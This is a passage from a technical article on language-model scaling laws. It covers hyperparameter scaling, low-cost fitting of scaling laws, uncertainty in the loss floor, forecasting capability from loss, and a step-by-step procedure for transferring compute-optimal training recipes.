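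Studies of larger models do not agree on one rule either. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best learning rate scales as N^−0.417 and the best batch size as N^0.145·D^0.460. In the three earlier studies they compared, the batch size depends on N alone or on D alone, with exponents from 0.38 to 0.70. They concluded that the transfer of such rules between settings "remains limited".

### Fitting a new law from cheaper runs

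If the settings do not transfer, they have to be tuned again, and small models need a lot of tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws to models from 4 million parameters upwards and varied the number of settings tried at each scale. No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 settings. One appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Good settings are easier to find for larger models. About 8 percent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, and 28 percent did at 134 million.

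This is feasible because compute grows with the square of model size when data grows in proportion. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or about 65,000 with 4 million.

Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, further reduce the compute needed by choosing the runs one at a time. A statistical model predicts the loss of every setting not yet tried, an algorithm picks the most promising one, and the search gradually moves up to larger budgets. They then fit the scaling law to measured losses where they exist and to predicted ones elsewhere. They simulated this on existing collections of runs, including the one from Ajroldi and colleagues, and got close to the fit from the full collection with 10 to 100 times less compute.

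Fits using 1 percent of the full compute predicted losses that differed from the full fit's by an average of 1.1 percent at 10^25 operations and 1.6 percent at 10^29. Because the loss is near its floor, lowering it by 1.1 percent at 10^25 operations takes about four times the compute under the refitted Chinchilla law. With 5 percent of the full compute, the difference was 0.22 percent, equivalent to a factor of 1.3 in compute. The comparison is with the full fit rather than a real run at 10^25, so any error in the full fit also affects the comparison.

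### Consequences for forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress project compute, convert it to a loss, and then convert the loss to a capability. Because the optimum is flat, errors in allocation have fairly little effect on the projected loss. In the worked example, even Kaplan's exponent raised the loss by only 0.038 nats. Allocation matters far more when forecasting how much text a lab will need, because the three recipes at 10^24 operations use 1,740, 1,020 and 235 billion tokens. Predicting when training will run out of text therefore requires the right exponent, while predicting loss mostly requires the right estimate of the irreducible loss.

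The floor is the least certain part of the projection. Leaving it out makes the projected loss too low, as the earlier comparison of fits with and without a floor showed, but fits that include it can disagree on its value. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the same runs with the Chinchilla formula and the Skaling law and got floors of 1.42 and 1.03 nats, respectively. The Skaling law predicted the loss of their held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model much better, with a typical error of 0.006 nats against 0.017. That is good evidence about which formula to use near the data, but weak evidence about the loss at a budget ten thousand times larger, where the floor dominates. The two formulas can also give very different compute-optimal ratios at frontier budgets.

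An efficiency gain can also depend on scale, although forecasters often treat it as a fixed multiple of compute. In the worked example, replacing Kaplan's exponent with the right one gives a gain of a factor of 1.1 at 10^21 operations, 1.4 at 10^22, 2.2 at 10^23 and 3.8 at 10^24. The compute multiple for diffusion models, by contrast, seems to stay nearly constant over the budgets tested so far.

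Turning loss into capability works within limits. Gadre and colleagues fitted

average error = e − k·exp(−g·L)

where L is the validation loss, and e, k and g are fitted constants. They chained it to their scaling law for loss, and from runs with 20 times less compute they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. They had much less success with individual tasks.

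The relation holds only among models trained on the same data. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), changing the pretraining data substantially shifted the relation between a model's losses on different datasets, while changing the tokeniser or the architecture made little difference. However, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that benchmark results fell on a single curve when plotted against validation loss in bits per byte, across several model sizes and strategies for expanding the training data. These findings are compatible if expanding a dataset changes it less than replacing it does. Developers keep changing their data, so a forecast several model generations ahead is closer to the case of replacement, and may predict loss correctly but capability incorrectly.

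### A procedure for moving a recipe

1. **Match the parameter count.** Find out whether the original ratio counts the input table, the output layer and attention, and convert it to your own count at the size you plan to train. Count the output layer in the compute. Six different ways of counting all gave usable laws in *Small-Scale Experiments*, so consistency matters more than the choice.

2. **Measure loss per character or byte.** Score every run on the same held-out text, with the same length of context in bytes. For a diffusion model, check how the loss weights the masking rates. Express the amount of data in bytes too if the tokeniser differs from the original one.

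3. **Run a small isoFLOP sweep.** At a minimum, use two budgets and five model sizes at each, and tune the learning rate and batch size for every size. The sizes should reach at least four times above and below the expected best. At 10^20 operations, a model twice the best size has a loss only about 0.02 nats higher, which is within the noise of a single run, while one four times the best size is 0.09 nats worse. Decay the learning rate in every run. Ajroldi and colleagues found that decay helps larger models and longer runs more, so skipping it could bend the fit.

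4. **Fit a floor, and fit it jointly.** If you are comparing two kinds of model on the same text, give them one shared floor when theory says they have one. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, a transformer design that performed worse at every tested size appeared to overtake its rival at larger scales when each had its own floor. With a shared floor, it stayed behind. Vary the ratio of tokens to parameters as well, to avoid the single-ratio problem that Kricheli and colleagues identified. Then hold out the largest run and check the prediction.

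5. **Take the constant from the sweep and be cautious about the exponent.** If noise puts each best size off by 30 percent, two budgets a hundredfold apart determine the exponent only to within about 0.08. That is no better than borrowing a value near 0.5 for text. The same sweep fixes the constant to well within the factor of two that costs 16 percent.

The sweep can be small. Five runs, each at a thousandth of the final budget, use half a percent of it, before tuning. If the borrowed exponent is wrong by 0.06, extrapolating a thousandfold wastes about 6 percent of the final run. Runs at a hundredth of the budget would cut that waste to under 3 percent, but five of them would use 5 percent of the budget, so the smaller sweep uses slightly less compute overall. For masked training, or for a domain as far from text as proteins, the exponent could be off by 0.2 or more. Extrapolating a thousandfold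 with that error would more than halve the effective budget of the final run, which justifies the larger sweep.
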